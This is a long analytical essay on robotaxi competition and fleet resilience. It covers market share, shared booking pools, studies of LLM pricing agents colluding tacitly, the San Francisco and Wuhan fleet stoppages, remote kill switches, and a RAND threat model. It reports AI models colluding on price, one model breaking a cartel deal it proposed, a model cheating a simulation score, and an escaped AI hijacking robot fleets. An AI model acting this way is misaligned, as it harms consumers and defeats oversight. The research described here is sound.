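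Trends in Waymo's market share are hard to read because the area it is measured over keeps changing. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) quotes a 2025 YipitData estimate of 27 percent for San Francisco. The drop since then does not necessarily mean that Waymo lost almost half its customers, because its share can also fall when it expands. When it opens in a new suburb, every Uber trip within that suburb enters the calculation, but few people there have tried Waymo yet. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026) therefore warns against reading short-term changes as passengers moving between Waymo and Uber.

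Waymo's share is smaller across California as a whole. Donnelly, citing the state regulator, puts Uber and Lyft together at 25 to 27 million trips a month. Waymo's 1.53 million rides in September 2026 would be between 5 and 6 percent of the three companies' combined total, although the two figures are from different years.

Wuhan, where Baidu's Apollo Go built one of its largest fleets, is harder to compare because the market share figure is old. In mid-2024, when Apollo Go had about 400 cars there, Chinese press reports put its share of the city's ride-hailing market at around 1 percent. Baidu planned to have 1,000 cars there by the end of that year, so the share has probably risen since.

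Waymo grew from nothing to its present share against a competitor with far more cars on the road. Sacra estimates that Waymo's passengers wait 15 to 20 minutes, compared with about six for an ordinary ride-hailing car. The distance formula implies longer waits for a sparser fleet, but many people choose Waymo anyway because they like the ride. Its competitor's denser fleet did not keep Waymo out, although it helped that Alphabet could pay for years of losses.

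Hubbard's figures show the effect of density within one company. As Waymo's service in California matured, the share of its miles with a passenger on board rose from 45 percent to around 58 percent. A rise in empty miles in the third quarter of 2026 then reversed about half of that gain. That quarter, the area in Waymo's filing grew from 1,796 to 6,298 census tracts, while rides fell by 3 percent. Expansion is only one possible cause of the increase in empty miles, but a company that adds cars to cover more territory may not gain density.

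The market may also be growing fast enough to support several fleets. Lyft's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company's rides in the part of the San Francisco area where driverless cars operate had risen by about 20 percent in a year. If robotaxis attract new passengers instead of only taking them from Uber and Lyft, every company's cars can be closer to its customers.

### Several fleets in one app

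Kondor and colleagues distinguish between splitting a market among companies and splitting its demand. Passengers benefit from having several companies, but the companies need more cars in total because each sees only its own requests. Companies can share requests while remaining separately owned.

Uber already offers something close to this. Besides its arrangement with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, it has signed agreements with Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide and others to carry passengers in their cars. Sacra describes this business as matching each rider with the nearest driverless vehicle, whoever runs it. A company that has just put 50 cars in a city can serve passengers who have never heard of it. It also needs a much smaller reserve of cars, because Uber's human drivers can take the trips its own cars can't.

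Kondor and colleagues would prefer a city or another neutral body to collect the requests. Any app could send a passenger's request to that body, any licensed operator could answer with a price and a waiting time, and the passenger would choose. Operators would also see where people wanted to travel across the whole city, which only the largest company knows today. Each operator would still decide separately where its idle cars should wait, so this system would not recover all the savings of a single dispatcher.

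Sharing requests could move the monopoly from the cars to the booking service. An app becomes more useful to passengers as more fleets join, and to fleets as more passengers do, so one app may come to dominate even where five companies own the cars. The app's owner would be less dangerous than a single operator in one respect, because it could not stop or redirect cars that were taking requests from elsewhere. But it could still deprive a company of customers by ranking it last, and a public pool would need rules against that.

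### Measurements that would answer the question

Nearly all the cost estimates so far come from simulations that use taxi records, and companies publish little data that could test them. Waymo does not disclose its fleet sizes (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), and California removes the number of trips in each district from the company's filings before publishing them. Regulators could ask every operator for the number of idle cars, the distance to each pickup and the waiting time, by district and by hour. They could then compare how these figures changed in cities where a second fleet arrived with how they changed in similar cities where none did.

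An experiment would provide even better evidence. A city with two or three robotaxi companies could pool all their requests in some weeks and keep them separate in others, choosing the weeks at random. If the separate weeks needed only 5 percent more cars for the same waiting times, there would be little reason to grant a monopoly. If they needed 40 percent more, the city would have good grounds for a permanent pool, but it would still have to show that a pool was not enough before licensing a single operator. The experiment would be most useful where demand is low, since the simulations predict a large penalty for splitting requests between companies in a city like Curitiba and almost none in Manhattan.

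To measure the value of data, an independent laboratory would need access to one large fleet's recordings. It could train the same model on a tenth of them, on half and on all, and test each version in a city the fleet had never visited. It should count the errors that cause crashes or leave a car stuck in the road, because a model's traffic predictions can keep improving long after passengers stop noticing the difference.

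## Do a few AI-run operators compete on price?

A city with three robotaxi fleets instead of one pays for some extra idle cars but may not get lower fares in return. If each company's pricing software learns that a fare cut only leads rivals to cut theirs, all three can keep fares high without their managers ever discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, companies began using language models to set prices too recently to leave much public data.

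### How a high price can last without an agreement

Suppose two robotaxi companies, A and B, set their fares once a month and earn the following profits.

| Fares that month | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | $5 million | $5 million |
| Both low | $3 million | $3 million |
| A low, B high | $8 million | $1 million |

If they competed for a single month, each would earn more with the low fare whatever the other did, so both would charge it and earn $3 million. But they set fares again every month. If A expects B to answer a cut by charging the low fare from then on, undercutting gains A $3 million in the first month and costs it $2 million every month after that.

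The choice depends on δ, the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives a month from now. Let H be each company's profit when both fares are high, L its profit when both are low, and U the profit of a company that undercuts alone. The high fare can last if

**δ ≥ (U − H)/(U − L)**,

which is 3/5, or 0.6, in this example. Interest alone would make next month's dollar worth about 99 cents today, so almost any company is patient enough. But δ also falls if the arrangement may end anyway. If there were an even chance each month that a newcomer would break it up, δ would be about 0.5 and A would do better to undercut at once.

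Fast software helps keep fares high. With δ at 0.9, undercutting pays only if B takes five months or more to respond. A program that checks its rival's fares every hour leaves the undercutter almost no time to profit.

The formula shows when high fares can last, but not whether they will arise. If both companies charge the low fare, neither gains by raising its own fare alone. Researchers have therefore run experiments to see what prices pricing programs end up charging.

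### What pricing programs do in simulated markets

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two copies of a simple Q-learning program sell similar products in a simulated market. The programs tried prices at random at first, then gradually favoured those that had earned the most profit. They had no way to communicate, yet they typically captured 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with competing sellers. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

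The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take decades at one price change an hour. The result also depends on the program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB had settled near the competitive price, but two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum allowed.

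Language models don't need this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. They ran the test 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. When the instructions stressed only profit, the copies' profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

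Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences of plans in the notes mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup, so avoiding price wars explains part of the behaviour but probably not most of it. In February 2026, two copies of GPT-5.2, a more capable model, still charged 1.79 on average in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

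How a company connects the model to its business can matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. When Bichler and colleagues had a language model choose one price every round from the full price history, two such sellers kept prices high even though the cheaper one took every customer. When the model instead reviewed a summary every 25 rounds and set the odds of charging each possible price, the two sellers drifted towards the competitive price. An authority that tested only the model could therefore misjudge the company using it.

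In all these tests the sellers could signal to each other only through their prices. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran a test in which sellers could also email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average.

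The models easily started an open cartel here but had difficulty maintaining it. But the set-up probably encouraged the cartel. In Andon Labs' earlier tests of this kind, the models could detect that they were in a simulation and nobody effectively enforced any rules, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

### Petrol stations and taxi fares

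German petrol stations provide the closest real-world test. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public list showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only after both had adopted the software. In an early version of the study, the increase was 28 percent and began about a year after the second station adopted the software.

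The delay suggests that the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other, as Calvano's did. But the researchers could not see the software, and some of their guesses about who used it may be wrong. Petrol stations also have fixed locations and sell almost the same product as their neighbours, which makes prices easy to compare.

The only evidence on price competition between robotaxis comes from fare surveys. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* compares the results with Obi's April 2025 survey, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) adds the figure for Tesla.

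| Average fare | April 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −4% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% |
| Tesla | not in survey | $8.17 | |

The gap between Waymo's and Uber's fares narrowed a lot, but almost three quarters of the narrowing came from Uber's fares rising. One would not expect that if Waymo's growth had started a price war. The rise isn't good evidence of collusion either, because the second survey covered the holiday season and Uber's fares also depend on what it pays its drivers.

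Tesla did compete on price, charging less than half as much as Uber. Its cars still had a human safety driver at the time, and passengers waited longer for them. According to Axios, Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. A newcomer has good reason to do this to win customers, but it may raise its fares once it has them.

### Rivals with different models

If similar programs settle on a high price easily, a mixture of programs might do so less easily. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using four sellers run by the cheapest language models from four companies. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted so high that they drove customers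 away.

Mixing different models in one market did not lower profits overall. Only the market with one seller per model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to open with the highest price and pull the others' prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek then charged a few cents less and earned more. A rule that punished whichever seller raised prices first could miss the sellers that gained most.

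Keppo and colleagues found that differences in aims, data or type of program lowered prices more than a difference in model size. Two copies of the DeepSeek-R1 model, both told to value long-run profit, charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 percent when one copy was told to maximise only immediate profit, to 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices, and to between 2 and 8 percent when the rival was a Q-learning program. With a large and a small version of the same model, it was still 21 percent. Buying AI from different suppliers may therefore do little for customers if the operators' systems all have the same aims and see the same data.

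The law offers little protection in this case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and companies that separately respond to each other's public prices have not made such an agreement. European law also covers looser forms of coordination, but it too lets companies adapt to what their rivals visibly do. If AI agents exchanged emails about a minimum price, as the vending machine operators did, the companies would have a much weaker defence. Courts have not yet settled how the law applies when no person intended the deal. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

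It isn't clear that a company could prevent collusion by telling its AI to compete. In a 2026 experiment described by Lee, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect, but penalties from outside the model did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

### Rivals with the same model or pricing vendor

Two operators that license the same language model may keep their data separate. A pricing vendor that collects private data from both can do much more than a shared model, because it knows what each operator's customers paid and how much capacity is idle. American authorities have acted against this kind of data sharing.

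The main case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), competing landlords sent RealPage unpublished data every day about their leases, renewals and vacancies, and the software used it to advise all of them. The government argued that the landlords broke the law both by sharing this data and by adopting a product they understood would align their rents. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

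RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved it in May 2026. The company may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. A separate *Final Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars the landlord Greystar from agreeing with other landlords to use a particular pricing product.

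Renters also sued, and in October 2026 a judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, which deny breaking the law, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The settlements don't cover RealPage, and several states are still pursuing their own claims against it. Because so many parties have settled, the courts have not decided whether the arrangement was illegal or how much it raised rents.

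Robotaxi companies that sent one vendor their private records of trips and idle cars would risk a similar case. But these settlements are mostly about private data, so two companies that gave the same language model only public fares would probably be within the law. Fish and colleagues simulated roughly this situation.

If one booking app sets the fare for every fleet it offers, the fleets don't compete on price inside that app, however many companies own them. In the shared pool that Kondor and colleagues propose, each operator would quote its own price, so one could charge less than the others.

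### One operator that sets every price

A company that runs all of a city's robotaxis can charge the high fare without a rival's cooperation. Setting its own prices doesn't break the rule against agreements. American law generally lets a monopolist charge what it likes if it won its position fairly, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids it to gain or keep that position by shutting rivals out. European law can treat an unfairly high price as an abuse in itself, though authorities rarely bring such cases. Unless merger control had prevented the monopoly from forming, passengers would depend mainly on fare regulation and alternatives such as buses to keep fares down.

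Two fleets that tacitly collude could be worse for a city than one. By the rough estimate for San Francisco, a second fleet's reserve of idle cars adds about 25 cents to the cost of each trip. If competition cuts the average fare by a dollar, passengers are still better off. But if both fleets charge the monopoly fare, the city has the extra cars without the lower fares. A regulator may also find it harder to justify capping fares in a market that looks competitive.

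### Entry, unequal costs and buyers with their own AI

Sceptics expect high prices to attract newcomers. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. In theory, too, high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. In Calvano's market, δ, the weight sellers place on future profits, must be at least 0.39 with two sellers and 0.56 with four. But a fourth or fifth robotaxi fleet may not be able to cover its costs outside the largest cities, because each fleet needs its own reserve of cars.

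Unequal costs should also make it harder to agree on a price, since the company with cheaper cars would prefer a lower fare. The companies might divide the market instead. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two language models that each sold two products divided the market without communicating, and each tended to withdraw from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Robot operators could divide a city by district in the same way, so that each resident faced a monopoly even though the city had two operators.

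Customers may soon have AI agents that compare every fare before each trip, which could make high fares either harder or easier to sustain. Undercutting becomes more tempting because the cheaper company wins more passengers. Suppose this raises the undercutter's profit in the example above from $8 million to $10 million. Sustaining the high fare then requires a δ of at least 0.71 instead of 0.6. But better comparison also makes a price war less profitable. If profits with both fares low also fall from $3 million to $1 million, the required δ drops to 0.56, below the original 0.6. The experiment by Bichler and colleagues suggests that better comparison may not lower prices, since some of their language models kept prices high even when every buyer chose the cheapest seller.

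Buyers' agents could do more good by asking for private quotes. A company that can't see its rival's discount can't quickly match it, and Keppo and colleagues found that prices were much lower when one seller knew less about the other's prices. An agent that booked rides for 50,000 people could also offer a whole year's business to one company, which would make a single secret price cut worth far more to the company that made it.

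To find out which side is right about robotaxis, researchers would need each operator's costs and the dates it changed its pricing software. They could then repeat the German study without having to guess which operators had adopted which software. If margins rose only after the last competitor in a city had switched, that would be strong evidence of tacit collusion. The sceptics would have support if fares stayed near cost for several years with two or three established fleets.

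A regulator could get an earlier answer by running the companies' actual pricing agents against each other in a simulated city, with the same instructions, data and update schedule they use in service. It could force one agent to cut its fares for a day and watch how the others respond. Competing sellers may also match a cut, so the regulator would mainly need to check whether fares then return to a level well above cost.

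## What dependence on one operator means when machines stop or are switched off

When a whole fleet stops, its passengers get no ride at all, which is worse than paying too much for one, and the stationary machines can block everyone else. The harm depends on how many machines stop together, how long they stay out of service and what people can use instead.

### The same average, a much worse day

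Suppose a city has 1,000 delivery robots and each one fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of one robot fails each day. More than five would fail on the same day only about once in five years, so a crew that could fetch and repair five robots a day would almost always keep up.

Now suppose the robots never fail separately, but a fault in their shared software stops all of them on one day in 1,000. The average is still one robot a day, but the city goes nearly three years without trouble and then loses 1,000 robots at once. The same crew would need 200 days to fetch them. An operator that published only its average reliability would give the same figure in both cases.

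If five operators with separate software ran 200 robots each, and each fleet stopped on one day in 1,000, residents would see a stoppage about every 200 days, instead of every 1,000 with a single operator. Each stoppage would affect only a fifth of the robots. All five fleets would practically never stop on the same day unless they shared something that could fail.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

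A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In doubtful cases, though, a car sent remote staff a request for confirmation and stood still until somebody answered.

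According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had little difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or return them to its depots, some of which had also lost power. Service resumed the next day except where the blackout continued.

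A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue reaches 100 after ten minutes, and a car that joins it then waits five minutes. While it waits, it may block other cars, which then send their own requests. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

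Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistakenly counts stops as cars when it reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops were caused by congestion, not dark traffic signals. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, a little over 60, people had to move the car.

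A few stops did serious harm. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

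GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that even the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had trouble reaching Waymo, and that the company stopped the service after he eventually wrote to its co-chief executive to demand it. The article also reports a 40 percent rise in emergency calls, but a blackout of this size would have raised them even without robotaxis.

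Waymo traced the backlog to the confirmation requests, a precaution it had introduced early on, when it had far fewer cars. The requests had worked well in smaller outages. Requesting confirmation from a person is sensible when a single car can't resolve a situation, but it works badly when the same event affects hundreds of cars and the same few people have to answer every request.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's product director, cars there no longer need to contact remote staff at every dark signal. This should shorten the queue for remote staff, but it also removes a human check and makes every car in the region depend on one central setting being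 right. City officials also wanted their own "avoid the area" notices to feed into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to that at a hearing in March.

In one respect, the stoppage called for more central direction. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free certain cars before the rest could move. That is hard to do if remote staff handle each car separately.

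### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, GDN Online reports, while Carscoops reports about 200. Baidu had more than 500 cars in the city, according to TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me*, so roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the fleet stopped. The other cars may have been parked or unaffected by the fault.

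The cars stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out. A man named Lu spent nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road among speeding lorries. He told City News Service that the emergency button was useless, and his video shows the car's phone line repeatedly disconnecting his calls (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

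Police reported no injuries. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) adds that there were no accidents either, but several other accounts mention collisions. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities divided liability for a crash involving a stopped robotaxi.

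The cause remains uncertain. Police blamed a "system failure", and Baidu had published neither the cause nor its repairs by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网's July commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a built-in rule to stop on the spot. Carscoops instead relays an unnamed source's unconfirmed claim that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data.

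A lost connection and a mistaken order call for different fixes. Engineers can program a car to pull over by itself when it loses its connection, and a draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope without remote help. Neither measure would protect a car from a mistaken order that it accepts as genuine.

Stopping on the spot may be reasonable when one car on a quiet street can't determine how to proceed. Industry analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought the system's designers may not have considered what happens to traffic when many cars stop at once. San Francisco's trouble also came from a rule that was cautious for a single car but caused harm when the whole fleet followed it.

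Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. It resumed in three districts in early August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily found that customers in Caidian, one of the three, could place an order but waited a long time without any car accepting it.

Wuhan could manage without Apollo Go for four months because it had other transport, as San Francisco did after Cruise's suspension. A city that relied on one fleet for most of its deliveries would have had to either restart the machines before anyone knew why they had stopped or go without those deliveries.

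### Empty batteries and flooded streets

Later stoppages had simpler causes. In July, holiday gridlock held some Waymo cars for so long that their batteries ran out, and they then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Cars caught in the same jam were losing charge at the same time, even though no software had crashed.

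Flooding has been harder to fix. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and sent out a software update. A car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta anyway. On 18 November, several cars blocked intersections in San Francisco during heavy rain and Waymo paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

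Deliberately pausing the service is much safer than having cars stop in the middle lane. But the pause meant there was no service in weather when many people would rather not walk, and passengers had to turn to companies with human drivers.

### Who can switch a machine off

In all of these cases the operator wanted its cars to work. An operator or manufacturer might also withhold machines on purpose, to punish a customer, enforce a contract or obey its government. The documented evidence is one reported use of a remote lock, one case of hidden locks with a dispute over who installed them, and one demonstration that a manufacturer had the access needed to withhold machines.

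In May 2022 CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that Russian troops had taken 27 John Deere farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, that spring. Some were moved more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked them remotely. Few people would object to disabling stolen harvesters, but whoever controlled the lock could also have used it against a farmer who had fallen out with the manufacturer.

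In the Polish case, several trains built by Newag would not start in 2022 after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers from Dragon Sector, who announced in December 2023 that they had found code that disabled trains under certain conditions, such as a long stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denies writing the code and has sued the researchers. If the researchers are right, the code was already on board and needed no outside signal, so cutting every outside connection would not have kept the trains running.

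In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mine, where outside signals could not reach them. It found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could in theory stop its bus remotely, though not steer it, because its remote access for updates and diagnostics included the control system for the battery and power supply. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, did not have remote updates. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, and Yutong says it uses its access for maintenance and follows the law.

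The maker of almost any machine that accepts remote updates has some power to disable it. Robotaxi companies use that power openly. During the blackout, Waymo deliberately suspended its service by telling its cars to park, reportedly at the mayor's demand.

Proven abuse is rare, which is somewhat reassuring, but that record comes from markets where customers could leave. A bus maker that stopped Oslo's buses over a dispute would probably never sell another one in Europe. An operator that already ran most of a city's machines would lose less by threatening to stop them, and might not have to carry out the threat. If it did stop them and called the stoppage a fault, the city would struggle to prove it was deliberate. Five months after the Wuhan cars stopped, outsiders still could not say whether they had lost their connection or received a command to stop.

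### Capable robots as a systemic vulnerability

Someone other than the operator could also take control of its machines. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research institute RAND, argue that advanced AI would make this far more dangerous. Today an attacker who breaks into a robot usually has to work out what to make it do, but with artificial general intelligence the attacker could give many robots a general aim and leave the details to the AI. A flaw shared by many machines might then let one attacker use them all.

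Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that can move around freely, handle objects with dexterity and run an AGI model on their onboard computers. Millions of such robots might be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, which could be a criminal, a terrorist group, a hostile state or an AI system that has escaped human control. The worst outcome they describe is a coordinated campaign against a country's infrastructure, with vehicles blocking the emergency services.

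They add that after an attack, people would distrust the robots and have to repair the damage themselves, but there might be too few trained workers left if robots had been doing that work. The same problem could arise after an accident. A city that used robots to maintain its power lines, for example, might have too few people who could repair them during an outage.

Their remedies have three layers. Safe design comes first, and it includes software that guides a failing robot to a place where it can wait without harm, which is what the Wuhan cars lacked. Security rules come next, against both physical tampering and hacking. At the top are liability, mandatory standards and, for the most dangerous combinations of features, bans. Their example policies include:

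- using narrow AI instead of AGI to control mobile robots
- accepting wireless signals only from authorised sources
- installing updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station
- giving authorised people a secure way to take over

The proposal with the widest effect is to prefer specialised machines, each with only the sensors, strength, movement and computing power its job requires. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hijacked humanoid. But buyers pay for versatility, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that few restrictions would reduce the danger without an economic cost. They also expect bans to be hard to agree on and harder to enforce, since a manufacturer could follow the wording of a rule while evading its purpose.

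Some of the proposals work against each other. A robot with little onboard computing power is less useful to an attacker but relies more on its connection, and a lost connection may have stopped the cars in Wuhan. Wired updates would slow down both a mass hijacking and urgent repairs. Waymo's new blackout warning has to reach cars on the road.

Authorisation protects people from outsiders, but not from the operator itself. If the unnamed source is right about Wuhan, Baidu's own engineers sent the order that stopped the cars, and a secure channel would still have delivered it. A city depends more on an operator's judgement and honesty as that operator shuts out everyone else more completely.

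Vermeer and colleagues' whole argument is a projection. They report no experiment in which an AI system took over a fleet, and they give no probability that one will. They think the benefits of most robots will probably outweigh the risks, and that existing security practice could handle much of the danger if companies applied it properly. They argue for acting early because designs and standards are easy to change while few capable robots are in use, which still seems to be the case in 2026, given how few humanoids are at work.

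### Repairs that reach every machine

An operator can use the same connection to stop a fleet or to repair it. When the maker of an ordinary car finds a defect, owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, and many never do. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo's November 2026 recall was a software update, so the cars could stay in service. Once an update is ready, it can reach a whole fleet overnight, faster than any city can teach all its human drivers a new rule.

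Preparing the update can take weeks, as it did for police hand signals, and the May update for flooded roads didn't prevent the incident in Atlanta. Restricting the cars is quicker, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the cars running.

Services run by people can also fail all at once. In December 2022 Southwest Airlines cancelled almost 17,000 flights over the holidays. A storm disrupted its flights, and its crew-scheduling system then lost track of where pilots and cabin staff were. The airline had planes and crews but couldn't match them up. In December 2005 a strike by New York's transit workers stopped the city's buses and subway for nearly three days. A strike can stop a service as completely as an operator switching off its machines, but thousands of people have to agree to it.

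Human drivers have an advantage in a blackout because each can decide what to do at a dark junction without asking anyone. But they make more mistakes on ordinary days, if Waymo's figures are right. The company told KQED that its cars had 88 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if the true figure is lower, a city might reasonably accept occasional stoppages in exchange for fewer serious injuries. Wang (2026) suggests in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that system-wide failures may still be harder for the companies to overcome than single accidents.

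### When a second operator helps

An operator can back up another only if it has spare machines. Suppose one company carries 80 percent of a city's deliveries, and another carries 20 percent but has capacity for 25 percent. If the larger company stops, the smaller one can take on only another 5 percent of the city's deliveries, one-sixteenth of what was lost. If five companies instead carried 20 percent each, all with capacity for 25 percent, any four could cover the deliveries of the fifth. Keeping spare machines makes competition more expensive, but it also allows competitors to fill in during an emergency.

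The operators must also fail for different reasons. Let p be the chance that an operator is down on a given day, and β the share of its stoppages that come from a cause which stops its rival too. The chance that both are down is then roughly

**βp + (1 − β)²p²**.

If each operator stops on one day in 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on β.

| Share of stoppages with a common cause (β) | Both operators down about once every |
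|---|---|
| None | 2,700 years |
| 1 percent | 250 years |
| 10 percent | 27 years |
| All | 2.7 years |

If a city paid for a second fleet but ignored the 10 percent, its backup would be a hundred times less reliable than the city thought.

Two operators can fail at the same time if they license the same robot model, rent computers from the same cloud company or charge their machines from the same substation. The San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Any fleet that relied on those networks could have lost contact with its remote staff. An earthquake could cut power, communications and roads together. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025),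 wants operators to prove that they could handle one.

A failed fleet can also block a working backup. During the blackout, city buses with human drivers got stuck behind stalled Waymo cars. A second robotaxi company would have had the same problem, even with different software. The danger is much smaller for machines that work on separate sites, such as farm robots.

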